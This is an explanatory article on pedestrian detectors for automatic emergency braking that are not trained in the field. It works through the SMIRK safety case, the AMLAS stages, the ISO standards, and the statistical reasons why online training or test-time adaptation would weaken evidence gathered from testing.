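# Pedestrian detectors that do not learn in the field, and the operational design domain they are validated for

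## How a pedestrian detector works and how its safety is argued

A pedestrian detector is a trained computer model that takes images from a car's camera and returns a box around each person it finds, with a confidence score for each box. Cars use such detectors in automatic emergency braking, and automated vehicles use them as part of the software that tracks what is on the road. Developers usually keep the model fixed between approved releases, so its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output for a given image, do not change. They also usually state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of road, weather, light, traffic and speed under which the driving function should work.

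Few pedestrian detectors have a safety argument that outsiders can read in full. One exception is the detector in SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians built by a Swedish group of researchers and companies. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, together with the code, data and test results. SMIRK has run only in a simulator, its makers warn against any use in a real vehicle, and its detector is several years old. It is still a useful example because anyone can check the reasoning against the evidence.

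### Training and use

Developers train a pedestrian detector by supervised learning, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes in general terms. The training set consists of *n* pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is an image, stored as a row of pixel values, and each y is its label, which gives the position and size of the box around the person. Some unknown function *f* would give the right label for every possible image, and training is a search for a function *h* that approximates *f*. A loss function measures how far *h*'s outputs are from the correct labels, and the training program adjusts the parameters of *h* to reduce the loss. The developers want low error on images that were not in the training set, a property known as generalisation.

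SMIRK uses a small version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of detectors that find and classify objects in a single pass over the image. The model has 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters. Borg and colleagues trained it from scratch on simulated images, for which the simulator supplied the correct boxes. The training program took eight images at a time, computed the loss and adjusted the parameters slightly to reduce it. It made ten passes through the data, and the resulting detector is a file of about 14 megabytes.

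Inference means running the trained model on a new image. YOLO divides the image into a grid of cells, each cell proposes boxes with confidence scores, and the program discards duplicate boxes. In SMIRK's system tests, inference took a median of 22 milliseconds and at most 52, fast enough for a camera that delivers ten images a second. Inference does not change the model's parameters, so a detector that has processed a million images on the road has the same parameters as on the day of its release.

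After training, the developers choose a confidence threshold, which is separate from the model. The system ignores any box that scores below it. Raising the threshold removes false detections but also makes the system miss some real people. Borg and colleagues set theirs at 0.448, using 27,843 images held back from training. At that value, the detector produced about one false detection per thousand images.

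### How developers count errors

A detection is rarely right to the pixel, so developers need a rule for when a box is close enough. They usually use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a person fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, and the detector returns a box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. SMIRK's tests require at least 0.5, so this box counts as a true positive. If the box were 20 pixels off, the IoU would be 2,000 / 6,000, or about 0.33, and the box would count as a false positive even though the detector had found the person.

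These counts give two rates, the miss rate and the number of false positives per image. Suppose 800 of 1,000 test images show one person each. If the detector places an acceptable box in 760 of the 800 and no box in the other 40, its miss rate is 40 / 800, or 5%. If it also returns five boxes where nobody is standing, it has 5 / 1,000 = 0.005 false positives per image, which would be written as 0.5% in SMIRK's documents. Developers divide by the number of images because the ordinary false positive rate requires a count of the places where a box is rightly absent, and they have no sensible way to count those.

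Borg and colleagues required at most 7% misses within 50 metres of the car and at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres. On the final verification images, the detector alone had 0.18% misses and 0.21% false positives, about twice the false positive limit. They calculated the miss rate over all images in range, nearly all of which show a person. Adding a second model, the anomaly detector, cut false positives to 0.015%, within the limit, but increased misses.

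Another requirement limits misses over runs of five consecutive images, but the paper gives two different limits. In the written requirement, at most 1% of runs may contain two or more images in which the system misses a person. The results section allows 3%. The detector and anomaly detector together had two or more misses in 2.3% of runs, which meets the 3% limit but not the written one.

These rates measure detection errors in images, not accidents. A false positive need not make the car brake unnecessarily, most often because the overlap rule can count a detection as an error even when the box contains a person. Borg and colleagues show a detection with an IoU of 0.4, where the predicted box is much larger than the person inside it. The test counts this as an error, but braking would be correct if that person were in the car's path. Most of the false positives within 80 metres that remained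 after anomaly detection were badly fitting boxes around distant children a few pixels tall. The SMIRK team therefore uses "false positive" only for the model's errors and "ghost braking" for unnecessary braking by the car.

Missing a person in a single image is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because a system that processes ten images a second and has four seconds before a collision gets about forty chances to find them. Paterson and colleagues make the same point about a stop sign detector, whose safety requirement depends on how many images the rest of the system needs before it can respond. These repeated chances provide limited reassurance, however, because errors in consecutive images tend to share a cause. If the detector misses a person because of an unusual coat, it is likely to miss them in the next image too.

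### From radar to brakes in SMIRK

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead of the car, and a program computes the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object both keep their present speed and direction. When that time falls below four seconds, the program sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector. At 70 km/h, the highest speed SMIRK is built for, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, close to the 80 metres in the requirements.

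If the detector finds no person, SMIRK does nothing. Its designers leave animals and other obstacles to other systems in the car. If the detector finds a person, the image goes to the anomaly detector, which can reject the detection if the image is too unlike the training data. A set of simple rules can also reject it, for example if the detected person appears to be in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks with enough confidence, SMIRK applies the brakes, in its first version always at full force. Once the anomaly detector has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it in later images, so the forty chances do not help a person rejected by mistake.

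The order of these steps limits what the safety argument covers. An object the radar misses never reaches the camera model, and the requirement on the detector applies only after a radar warning. The simulations were also not a hard test of the radar, because every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature.

The system as a whole has one top-level safety requirement, to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This covers the two hazards that the developers identified in a workshop. A missed pedestrian is a failure to brake for a person on a collision course. Ghost braking is hard braking when no person is on a collision course, for instance because the detector has mistaken a traffic cone for a pedestrian.

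Borg and colleagues judged each hazard by its severity and its controllability, which is the driver's ability to prevent the harm. They rated a missed pedestrian as very high in severity, with a high risk of death, and high in controllability, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as high in severity, since it can also kill, and very low in controllability, because the driver could not counteract it.

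These ratings explain much of the design. SMIRK has two checks that can cancel a detection and none that can restore a person the detector missed. When a check cancels a detection, the car continues and the driver remains in charge. This is defensible as long as the driver is watching the road. Without such a driver, nobody would be there to respond to a pedestrian the system missed, and this design would be much harder to justify.

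### Safety cases and the AMLAS stages

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. It starts from one broad claim and divides it into narrower claims until a document or test result can support each one. The nuclear, rail, aviation and defence industries used safety cases long before machine learning. The broad claim in SMIRK's safety case is that the pedestrian recognition component (the detector, the anomaly detector and the logic around them) meets its safety requirements within the ODD, which is deliberately limited to a rural road on a clear day, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

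Borg and colleagues built the case with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. It has six stages:

1. The developers define the component, the system around it and its operating environment, and they identify the safety requirements that the component has to meet.
2. They translate those requirements into measurable ones for the model, on its performance and on its robustness to expected variation in the images.
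3. They specify, generate and check three separate sets of data, for development, internal testing and verification.
4. They train the model on the development data and check it against the requirements on the internal test data.
5. They test the finished model on the verification data, which must not have influenced the training in any way.
6. They put the model into the complete system and test whether the system meets its safety requirements in the intended environment.

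Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result. Even for SMIRK's narrow domain, the method required 34 items of evidence and argument.

The strength of such a case depends on how well the developers carry out each stage, and SMIRK's record is mixed. The thresholds set in stage 2 are a weak point. Paterson and colleagues recommend first deciding how many stop signs a car may miss in 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, then estimating how many it will meet, and deriving the required detection rate from those two numbers. Borg and colleagues instead took their main figure, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, then confirmed in tests that SMIRK could reach it. The tests show that the target is attainable, but they cannot show whether a system that reaches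 it is safe enough.

The separation of data in stages 3 and 5 was stricter. The team trained the detector on three of the simulator's eight human figures and kept three others, including a child and a construction worker, for verification. Engineers from a company that was not involved in developing the model led the verification. But all the images came from one simulator, in which little except the clouds changes between scenes and only scripted objects appear. The verification is therefore good evidence that the detector works on unfamiliar figures, but poor evidence of how well it works in unfamiliar surroundings.

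For stage 6, the team ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. SMIRK began to brake at the first possible image in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two failures, the person started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, which left about one second to stop, so a better detector would not have helped. In 13 further scenarios, the team put cones, cubes and other simple shapes in the car's path, and SMIRK did not brake for any of them.

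### The standards for road vehicles

AMLAS is a voluntary method. The car industry also has standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262, the established series on functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. But a pedestrian detector can cause harm without any malfunction. The camera and computer can both work, and the software can run exactly as its developers wrote it, while the model still returns no box for a person in the road.

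ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses this second kind of hazard, in which the function works as built but is not good enough for the situation. It lists causes that include failure to perceive the surroundings correctly and lack of robustness to changes in sensor input or environment, and it names machine learning as a technology for which these matter. The standard applies to emergency intervention systems as well as automated driving, so it covers systems like SMIRK. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from those they know, and estimate how likely the car is to meet dangerous conditions they have not yet found. The SMIRK team used this process to identify hazards and derive system requirements, and used AMLAS to produce the evidence about the model.

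In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It adapts and extends both earlier standards for AI components, with requirements on data, testing, the safety argument and measures during operation, including retraining and renewed approval. It is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full international standard. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

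The new document does not specify how good a pedestrian detector has to be. AI has too many uses in cars and changes too fast for ISO to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The developers of each system have to choose their own limits for misses and false positives, and argue in their safety case that those limits are strict enough.

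## What "no online training" means

SMIRK's test results apply to a car on the road only if the car is running the model that was tested. Developers ensure this by ruling out online training. Online training means changing the detector's parameters during operation, using data from that operation, without a new release.

### The definition

Written as a function, the detector is *f*(x; θ), where x is the camera image and θ stands for all the parameters. Offline training fixes θ before release, using stored data. If θₖ is the set of parameters in release *k*, the assumption of no online training is that

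θ(t) = θₖ at every moment *t* between the installation of release *k* and that of release *k* + 1,

and that each release has been through approval. SMIRK contains two trained models, so the condition has to hold for both. The anomaly detector has its own parameters, which Borg and colleagues set before release using part of the same development data.

The detector's parameters in the car may differ from the ones that training produced. Paterson and colleagues describe a detector that its developers train with one software library and then convert to run on a lighter one in the car's computer. The converted model, which is the one that stays fixed in use, stores each parameter at lower precision, so 0.1274 might become 0.13. This rounding, called quantisation, changes θ without any learning and can make the detector worse, so Paterson and colleagues rerun the verification on the car's hardware.

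With θ fixed, the detector produces the same boxes for the same image on the first day and the last, apart from tiny rounding differences. Those boxes may still be wrong. The system as a whole may also respond differently to the same image, because other parts of it retain information from earlier inputs.

### Parameters and memory

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples of useful memory. In the first, the detector briefly loses a pedestrian who passes behind an obstacle. People do not vanish, so the system can ignore a gap of a few images. In the second, a detector has to reach 80% accuracy but cannot do so on every image, so the system takes the majority result over several consecutive images. If errors in consecutive images were independent, a majority of five would be right about 94% of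 the time. They are not independent, so the real gain is smaller.

Engineers call such memory the system's state. With sₜ for the state after image *t*, the system computes

outputₜ = *F*(xₜ, sₜ₋₁; θ) and sₜ = *G*(xₜ, sₜ₋₁; θ).

In the majority vote over five images, *s* holds the last four results. Whether a new image decides the vote therefore depends on those results, while θ stays the same.

The line between state and parameters is mathematically arbitrary. An engineer could move θ into *s*, make the learning rule part of *G*, and describe any system that learns on the road as a fixed function with a very large memory. But state and parameters serve different purposes. State describes the present scene, such as where a person stood half a second ago, and is no longer useful when the scene ends. Parameters determine how the detector interprets every image, including images unrelated to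 the ones that changed them. A bad entry in a tracker's memory may affect one pedestrian for a second or two, whereas a bad parameter change can affect every pedestrian from then on.

The difference also matters for testing, because developers can test a memory of a few seconds by replaying short sequences of images, but they cannot replay every driving history a car might have. To check that the system is not learning, an engineer can clear its memory of recent scenes at the start and end of a day's driving, run it on the same recorded sequence each time and compare the boxes. If the boxes differ by more than rounding, something that should have stayed fixed has changed.

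By this standard, SMIRK's rule that a rejected object stays rejected is memory, not training, because its effect ends with the object. Borg and colleagues justify the rule on the grounds that their ODD allows only one object in each scenario. Such memory can still be dangerous on a busy street, where a tracker might confuse a rejected cone with a person walking past it, and the system would then reject the person too. The assumption of no online training does not protect against that kind of error.

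### Settings around the model

Some systems keep θ fixed but adjust the settings around the detector. In camera self-calibration, for example, software uses the camera's images to estimate how the camera is mounted. Suppose a camera sits 1.4 metres above a flat road and the system calculates a person's distance from the angle between the horizon and their feet. At 50 metres, that angle is about 1.6 degrees. If the camera has tilted by half a degree and the system does not correct for it, the estimate becomes about 38 or 73 metres, depending on the direction.

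Self-calibration does not count as online training here, although it learns a number from data collected in operation. It estimates a physical quantity that a technician could measure independently, and the developers can set limits on the correction and test the detector within them. It can also help keep a fixed model valid. Borg and colleagues required the camera position in their training images to be representative of the position on the car, and a correction for tilt brings the images back towards that position. Self-calibration would count as online training if the software chose whichever correction gave the highest confidence scores, because the system would then be adjusting itself to its own detections.

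A confidence threshold that adjusts to light may or may not involve online training. SMIRK's threshold is constant, but another system might use 0.45 in daylight and 0.40 at dusk, with both values and the switching point set before release. That is still a fixed function that takes the light level as an extra input. The developers can test it at both values, and they need to, because error rates measured at 0.45 may not hold at 0.40.

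Suppose instead that the system raises its threshold whenever a driver overrides the brakes. The threshold then depends on the car's history, and a driver who often overrides correct braking will gradually make the system ignore people. It is better to treat this as online training, because the car is learning a lasting rule for handling future images, and the developers have not tested the resulting rule. A narrow reading of the definition would still allow it, since the threshold lies outside the model and θ does not change.

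### Test-time adaptation

The hardest case is test-time adaptation, a family of methods that adjust a trained model to the images it receives in use. Many image models contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. For a value *z*, such a layer computes

*z*′ = γ(*z* − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that value over the training images, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned during training. All four stay fixed in ordinary use.

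The simplest form of test-time adaptation recomputes μ and σ from incoming images. If the training images gave μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, with γ = 1 and β = 0, a value of 0.4 becomes −0.5. At dusk the values might have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the recomputed statistics would turn the same 0.4 into +1. This can help if the evening light has shifted all the values in the same way, because the new statistics can undo the shift and give the rest of the network inputs closer to those it was trained on.

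Systems often make this change gradually, with a running average. If each new batch of images counts for 10%, the stored average moves from 0.5 to 0.48 after the first batch and to about 0.37 after the tenth. The detector's output for the next image therefore depends on the road the car has just driven. A tunnel or a long stretch without people also changes the statistics, and the change remains for a while afterward.

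A more ambitious form also changes γ and β. The car has no correct labels for the images it meets, so the program needs another goal, and a common choice is to make the model's outputs more certain. For a score *p*, the uncertainty can be measured as

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 0.97 for a score of 0.6 and 0.29 for a score of 0.95. After each batch, the program adjusts γ and β slightly to reduce *H*. Nothing in this formula depends on whether a person is really there. The program can reduce uncertainty by pushing a correct detection towards 1, but also by pushing a real person's score towards 0.

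This second form is plainly online training, even if it changes only a small share of the parameters. Recomputing μ and σ should count as online training too, though the case is less clear because it involves no labels or loss function, and engineers may think of it as preparing the input. The values of μ and σ come from training and help determine the output for a given image, so they belong to θ. A system that replaces them with values computed on the road fails the check with the recorded sequence. Resetting the values at the start of each journey limits how far they can drift, but the model still changes during the journey.

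One exception is a detector with a layer that computes its statistics from the current image alone and then discards them. The same image always gives the same result, so the detector is fixed, as long as the developers tested it in that form.

### Recording, shadow models and fleets

Recording images for later retraining is not online training, because recording does not change the detector in the car. The images become training data only after they leave the car, and people can inspect, label or reject them before anyone trains a new model.

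Developers may also run a new model silently beside the old one. Hawkins and colleagues call this a shadow deployment and recommend it for evaluating a system in its real environment while another, stable system is in use. It is compatible with a fixed model as long as the new model's output cannot reach the brakes. The two models may still compete for computing time. SMIRK's camera delivers an image every 100 milliseconds, and its detector can take 52 milliseconds to process one. If a second model of the same speed ran first on the same processor, the pair could need 104 milliseconds, so the old model would sometimes finish after the next image arrived, even though its parameters had not changed.

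Fleet-wide learning can take two forms. In the simpler one, many cars send images to the developer, who trains a new model centrally. This is offline training with a larger collection of images. In federated learning, each car trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends back only the resulting change in the parameters. If *N* cars return changes Δ₁ to Δ_N, the server can combine them as

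θ_new = θ + (Δ₁ + … + Δ_N)/*N*.

Federated learning trains the detector in the cars, often while they are in use. Whether this counts as online training depends on which parameters control the car. The deployed detector is fixed if each car keeps driving with θ until the developer has tested and approved θ_new, but a car that starts using its own altered copy at once is training online. Even with a fixed detector, an AMLAS safety case needs evidence that the training data were relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, which a developer who never receives the images will struggle to provide.

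A monthly over-the-air update, which a car downloads through its mobile connection, is not online training either. The car receives twelve fixed models a year, one after another. The definition allows updates at any frequency, provided that someone examines each specific set of parameters before it controls a car and is able to reject it. A program that retrained the detector every night and sent the result straight to the cars would not meet this condition, because each version would have a release number but nobody would have evaluated it.

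### How the guidance states the assumption

The published guidance is less explicit than this definition. Hawkins and colleagues write that AMLAS has "a primary focus on off-line supervised learning", which limits the scope of the guidance but prohibits nothing. They add that the guidance, particularly on safety requirements and data management, may also be useful for other types of machine learning.

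In "off-line supervised learning", "supervised" describes what a model learns from (labelled examples), and "off-line" describes when it learns. Paterson and colleagues still focus on off-line supervised learning in the 2025 version, and they list reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, among the areas that need further work. They also report that another team has applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis. Extending the method to another kind of learning is different from letting a model learn during use.

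The deployment stage provides the clearest support for a fixed model. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to follow this stage for the first deployment and for "any subsequent deployment required to update the component". A detector that changed its parameters after every batch of images would in effect be updated several times a minute, and no developer could repeat the integration tests that often. The requirement therefore implies that the model stays fixed between updates, although it does not mention online training.

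The word "online" can mislead here, because Paterson and colleagues also call for "online monitoring", which means checking at run time whether the component still meets its safety requirements, so that the system can switch to another component or mode if it does not. This monitoring does not change the component's parameters. Paterson and colleagues plan to extend AMLAS to continuous assurance throughout a system's life.

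The assumption that the detector does not change in operation is also implicit in SMIRK's safety case. In the deployment stage of the case, Borg and colleagues claim that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements in the test scenarios and continues to meet them during operation. They support the second claim with the anomaly detector and with the driver, who stays in control when the anomaly detector rejects a detection. No step in the argument covers a detector whose parameters change. The published code, hosted by the Swedish research institute RISE, is consistent with this reading, because developers train the model with a command that is separate from the driving function.

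The data requirements also imply offline training without naming it. Borg and colleagues took several of them from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020), including the rule that every pedestrian in the data must have a correct label. Developers can check this for a stored set of images. A car that trains on images it collects while driving has no such labels, and if it uses its own detections instead, every person it misses is labelled as empty road.

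### Where regulators draw the line

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not ban online training. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after being placed on the market to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A detector that trains on its own output, including its missed pedestrians, has a closely related problem.

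Article 43 of the Act covers the assessment that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. The Act therefore distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones, while the definition used here depends on whether a change is made through a release. A planned form of test-time adaptation could satisfy Article 43 and still be online training.

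These articles do not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle approval laws. When the European Commission adopts further rules under those laws, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Those requirements include the provision on feedback loops, which could therefore come to apply to cars, but not the provision on planned changes, which is part of the Act's own assessment procedure.

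The EU Aviation Safety Agency is more restrictive. The second issue of its machine learning guidance, from March 2024, covers models trained offline and excludes learning during operation. An aircraft manufacturer therefore cannot use it to justify a system that learns in flight. This exclusion is close to the assumption behind SMIRK, but the guidance does not apply to cars.

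## Why a fixed model matters for the safety argument

Developers test a pedestrian detector on a limited number of people and then make a claim about millions of people it has yet to meet. The step from test results to the road depends on this argument:

1. The tests measured the error rate of one particular model.
2. The car on the road runs the same model.
3. The road supplies inputs like those in the tests.
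4. So the measured error rate carries over to the road, within the statistical uncertainty of the tests.

It is hard to show that conditions on the road resemble those in the tests. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often assume they do, although this assumption fails, for example, when a model trained on daytime images is used at night. Showing that the car runs the tested model is comparatively easy if the model is fixed. The developers compute a short digital fingerprint of the parameter file, and the car recomputes it at every start and compares the two. If the model trains while in use, the first update changes the parameters and the fingerprints no longer match.

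An error rate may seem an odd thing to attribute to a fixed detector, which does not fail at random. As Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, explain, the element of chance is whether the car happens to meet an input that triggers one of its faults. Let an encounter be one approach to one person, and count it as a miss if the detector does not find the person in time to brake. For a model with parameters θ, some set *F*(θ) of possible encounters will end in a miss, and the miss rate is the probability of meeting one of them:

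*r*(θ) = P(encounter is in *F*(θ)).

A test samples encounters and counts how many fall in *F*(θ). If the parameters change to θ′, the set becomes *F*(θ′), which may be smaller but has not been measured.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a detector with miss rate *r* goes through *n* independent encounters. It finds everyone with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *r* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

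(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 in the rule of three is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. If a detector misses no pedestrians in 3,000 encounters, the rule puts its miss rate at no more than about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A single miss would raise that bound to about 0.16%.

Kläs and colleagues apply the same kind of statistics to a stop sign detector. They want to show with 99.99% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.2% of signs. With 100,000 test images, the detector may miss at most 148. This observed rate of 0.148% has to be below 0.2% to allow for chance in which images were sampled.

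In SMIRK's verification data, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate depends heavily on what counts as one independent encounter. Within 50 metres, the detector missed the person in 165 of 92,592 images. If the images were independent, the bound would be 0.20%, barely above the measured 0.18%. But Borg and colleagues took their verification images of pedestrians from 1,848 scripted scenarios, about 110 images from each, and consecutive images are nearly identical. If each scenario counts as one encounter, the bound would be 0.16% even with no misses. The scenarios also reuse the same three human figures, so for a claim about people of any appearance, *n* is closer to 3, and the exact formula then gives a bound of 63%. None of these figures is a strict bound, because the team chose the scenarios from a regular grid and not at random.

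### What a nightly change does to the evidence

If the 3,000 clean encounters came from a car that drove for 30 days, encountered 100 people a day and retrained its detector every night, the record would cover 30 different models with 100 encounters each. The upper bound on any one model's miss rate would then be about 3%. The pooled record would still show that the 30 models' average miss rate was at most about 0.1%, but 29 perfect models and one that misses 3% of people would have the same average. The model used on day 31 would have no encounters on record, so the earlier data could not bound its miss rate without an assumption about how the models resemble each other.

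Learning also splits the evidence between cars. If 1,000 cars run the same fixed model and each has three clean encounters, the developers can pool them into 3,000. If every car has trained its own version, there are only three encounters as evidence for each version, and the bound is 63% again.

Kläs and colleagues have a formula for a related problem, the use of a detector outside the conditions it was tested for. They assume the worst, that it always fails there. If *q* is the share of such use, then

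*r*(road) ≤ *r*(test) × (1 − *q*) + *q*.

In their example, *q* is 0.05%, so the tests have to support a rate of 0.15% to meet the 0.2% target. The same formula works if *q* is the share of encounters handled by an untested model. If the detector learns every night, *q* is 100% from the second day, and so is the bound. The old tests can then no longer rule out that the detector will miss every pedestrian, though they don't show that it will.

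Developers cannot rely on a small change to the parameters having a small effect, although it often will. SMIRK offers a comparison, although its team made the change before release and it involved no learning on the road. They tested the detector alone and then with the anomaly detector. On the internal test data, this addition raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 173 to 193, an increase of about a tenth. On the verification data, which showed different human figures, it raised them from 165 to 2,927, about eighteen times as many. About 92% of the extra misses were images of the construction worker, while only 13 were of the adult woman. The complete system still met its limit of 7% misses, but anyone who had seen only the internal tests would have expected a much smaller increase.

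Developers who use online training could test the learning procedure instead of each version of the detector it produces. They could run the detector and its learning rule through many simulated driving histories and test the model that results from each. This is sound in principle, but each independent sample is a whole history. To show that fewer than 0.1% of histories end in a bad detector, the developers would need about 3,000 histories without a bad result. Testing each resulting model on 3,000 encounters would take about nine million encounters in total, and the simulated histories would also have to resemble those of real cars.

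Testing every new version takes no less work. A car that learns every night would need 3,000 fresh encounters a night, or about 1.1 million a year. The developers could reuse one stored set, but if the program keeps only versions that pass it, the set gradually becomes part of the training and its results look better than they should. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls for safety cases in which evidence from operation can strengthen or overturn earlier claims, but says researchers still have to develop the rules for doing so.

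### What a proven limit on the change could save

Developers would not need to repeat all the tests if they could prove that an update has little effect. Suppose they prove that the new model can give a worse result than the old one in at most a share *d* of encounters. Then

*r*(θ′) ≤ *r*(θ) + *d*.

With the earlier bound of 0.1% and *d* = 0.02%, the new bound is 0.12%, and no new encounters are needed. If the limit applies to each nightly step, the bound rises by *d* every night and reaches 0.7% after 30 nights. If it applies to the total distance from the released model, the bound stays at 0.12% however long the car keeps learning.

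*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) follows the second approach. The method looks for a region of parameter values in which the model provably still meets a chosen specification, so that an update inside the region does not need fresh validation. A region that contains only the original parameters is trivially valid but allows no learning. The method's practical value depends on how large a region the developers can prove safe.

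Other methods check a particular change to the network. *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) compares several, including differential verification, which limits how far the outputs of two fixed networks can differ. Developers run it offline before deploying the new network. The test-time adaptation methods in the same comparison provide no guarantee for individual outputs.

These proofs are hard to obtain for large models. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) describes verification as possible for small and medium networks, and Paterson and colleagues write that the techniques do not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry. The proofs also cover only properties that can be stated mathematically, such as a box staying in place when the pixels change slightly. The quantity *d* is a share of real encounters with people, and no formula describes all of those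 encounters. Developers would have to estimate *d* from a sample, which requires some of the testing they wanted to avoid.

### What can go wrong when a detector learns on the road

A detector that learns new conditions can get worse at old ones. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, lists this loss, called catastrophic forgetting, as one of the two main problems in its field. The detector uses the same parameters in all conditions, so a week of updates in fog may make it better at detecting faint grey figures but worse at detecting people in bright sun. When the fog clears, the car returns to the conditions for which it has the most evidence, but that evidence came from the model as it was before the updates.

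Restricting the updates to a few parameters does not fully solve the problem. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Continual Adaptation* that changing some parameters using a few images can make the fixed ones less effective. All the parameters were trained together, so the fixed ones now receive values they were not trained for. Another remedy is to pull the model back towards its released state. *TTA-DAME* (2025), an entry in a competition on adapting object detectors to changing driving conditions, does this by restoring randomly chosen parameters during adaptation.

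The other main problem described in the survey is error accumulation, which occurs because the detector has no correct labels on the road. Many methods instead train the model on its own detections, called pseudo-labels. Suppose the program accepts a detection as a label if its score is at least 0.3. A person who scores 0.35 becomes a positive example, and training raises the score for similar people. A person who scores 0.28 counts as background, and training lowers the score for similar people, so the next one may get 0.25. The detector becomes more certain in both cases, although it is wrong in the second.

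Self-labelling also weakens the premise that the road resembles the tests. The images are still the same, but they come without the correct labels that the developers' data had. The 3/*n* bound assumes that errors are independent, and self-labelling breaks this assumption because each missed person makes the next similar miss more likely.

*Not Every Correction Helps* (2026) notes that confidence scores reflect only the model's certainty about itself, so they cannot reliably separate good labels from bad ones. The paper's method leaves the trained model frozen and corrects its outputs using information accumulated from earlier images. This avoids damaging the parameters, but the corrected outputs still depend on which images the system has already processed, so testing the frozen model alone would not cover them.

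*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes slow accumulation of errors, called drift, from rapid accumulation, called collapse. Its method adjusts the labels so that, over a recent window, each class appears about as often as the user expects. By default, all classes get equal shares. That may suit a balanced benchmark, but a country road can go an hour without a pedestrian, while a school street can have dozens in a minute. A wrong expectation would push the system toward false detections on the country road or missed pedestrians on the school street.

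*Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025) reports that when a model assigns a class to every pixel, a task called segmentation, changing conditions consistently reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others. An average over all classes can therefore hide a drop in accuracy in recognizing people.

Learning in the field also gives attackers a way to change the model. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) tested attacks on several established adaptation methods and found that manipulated input could raise their error rates. The experiments used image classifiers and standard benchmarks, so they do not show how easy it would be to attack a car. A misleading image can fool a fixed detector only while the image is present, but it can change a detector that learns, causing errors that affect other people after the image is gone.

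Offline training does not remove this risk. *ShrinkBox* (2025) shows that corrupting training data can create a hidden fault in a driver-assistance detector and disrupt collision avoidance. Developers can at least inspect stored data before release, though ordinary tests may miss a fault that appears only under special conditions. SMIRK's safety case does not cover this risk for either kind of training, because Borg and colleagues excluded deliberate attacks, as ISO 21448 does.

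Finally, learning makes crashes harder to investigate. With a fixed model, investigators can rerun the event using the release number, the recorded images and the system's short-term memory. With online training, they also need the parameters from the moment of the crash. Saving these is easy if the model updates nightly, since a year of files of SMIRK's size would take up about 5 gigabytes. But some methods update after every image, and at ten images a second, saving each version would take about 500 gigabytes an hour. The car could instead record every image and random choice since the last saved version, so that investigators could repeat the learning step by step. Even then, they would learn about only one car, whereas a fault found in a fixed model is present in every car that runs it, so developers know where to look for it.

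### The case for adaptation

Test evidence for a fixed model still applies to that model, but it can become less relevant each year. Kläs and colleagues allow for this by letting the share of use outside the tested conditions grow over time, as cars cross borders and as signs, buildings and road users change. Weather can have the same effect within minutes. A pass in clear-weather tests probably gives a driver little reassurance in fog, even if the detector has not changed since. A method that improves detection at once, without labels or a new release, could save lives.

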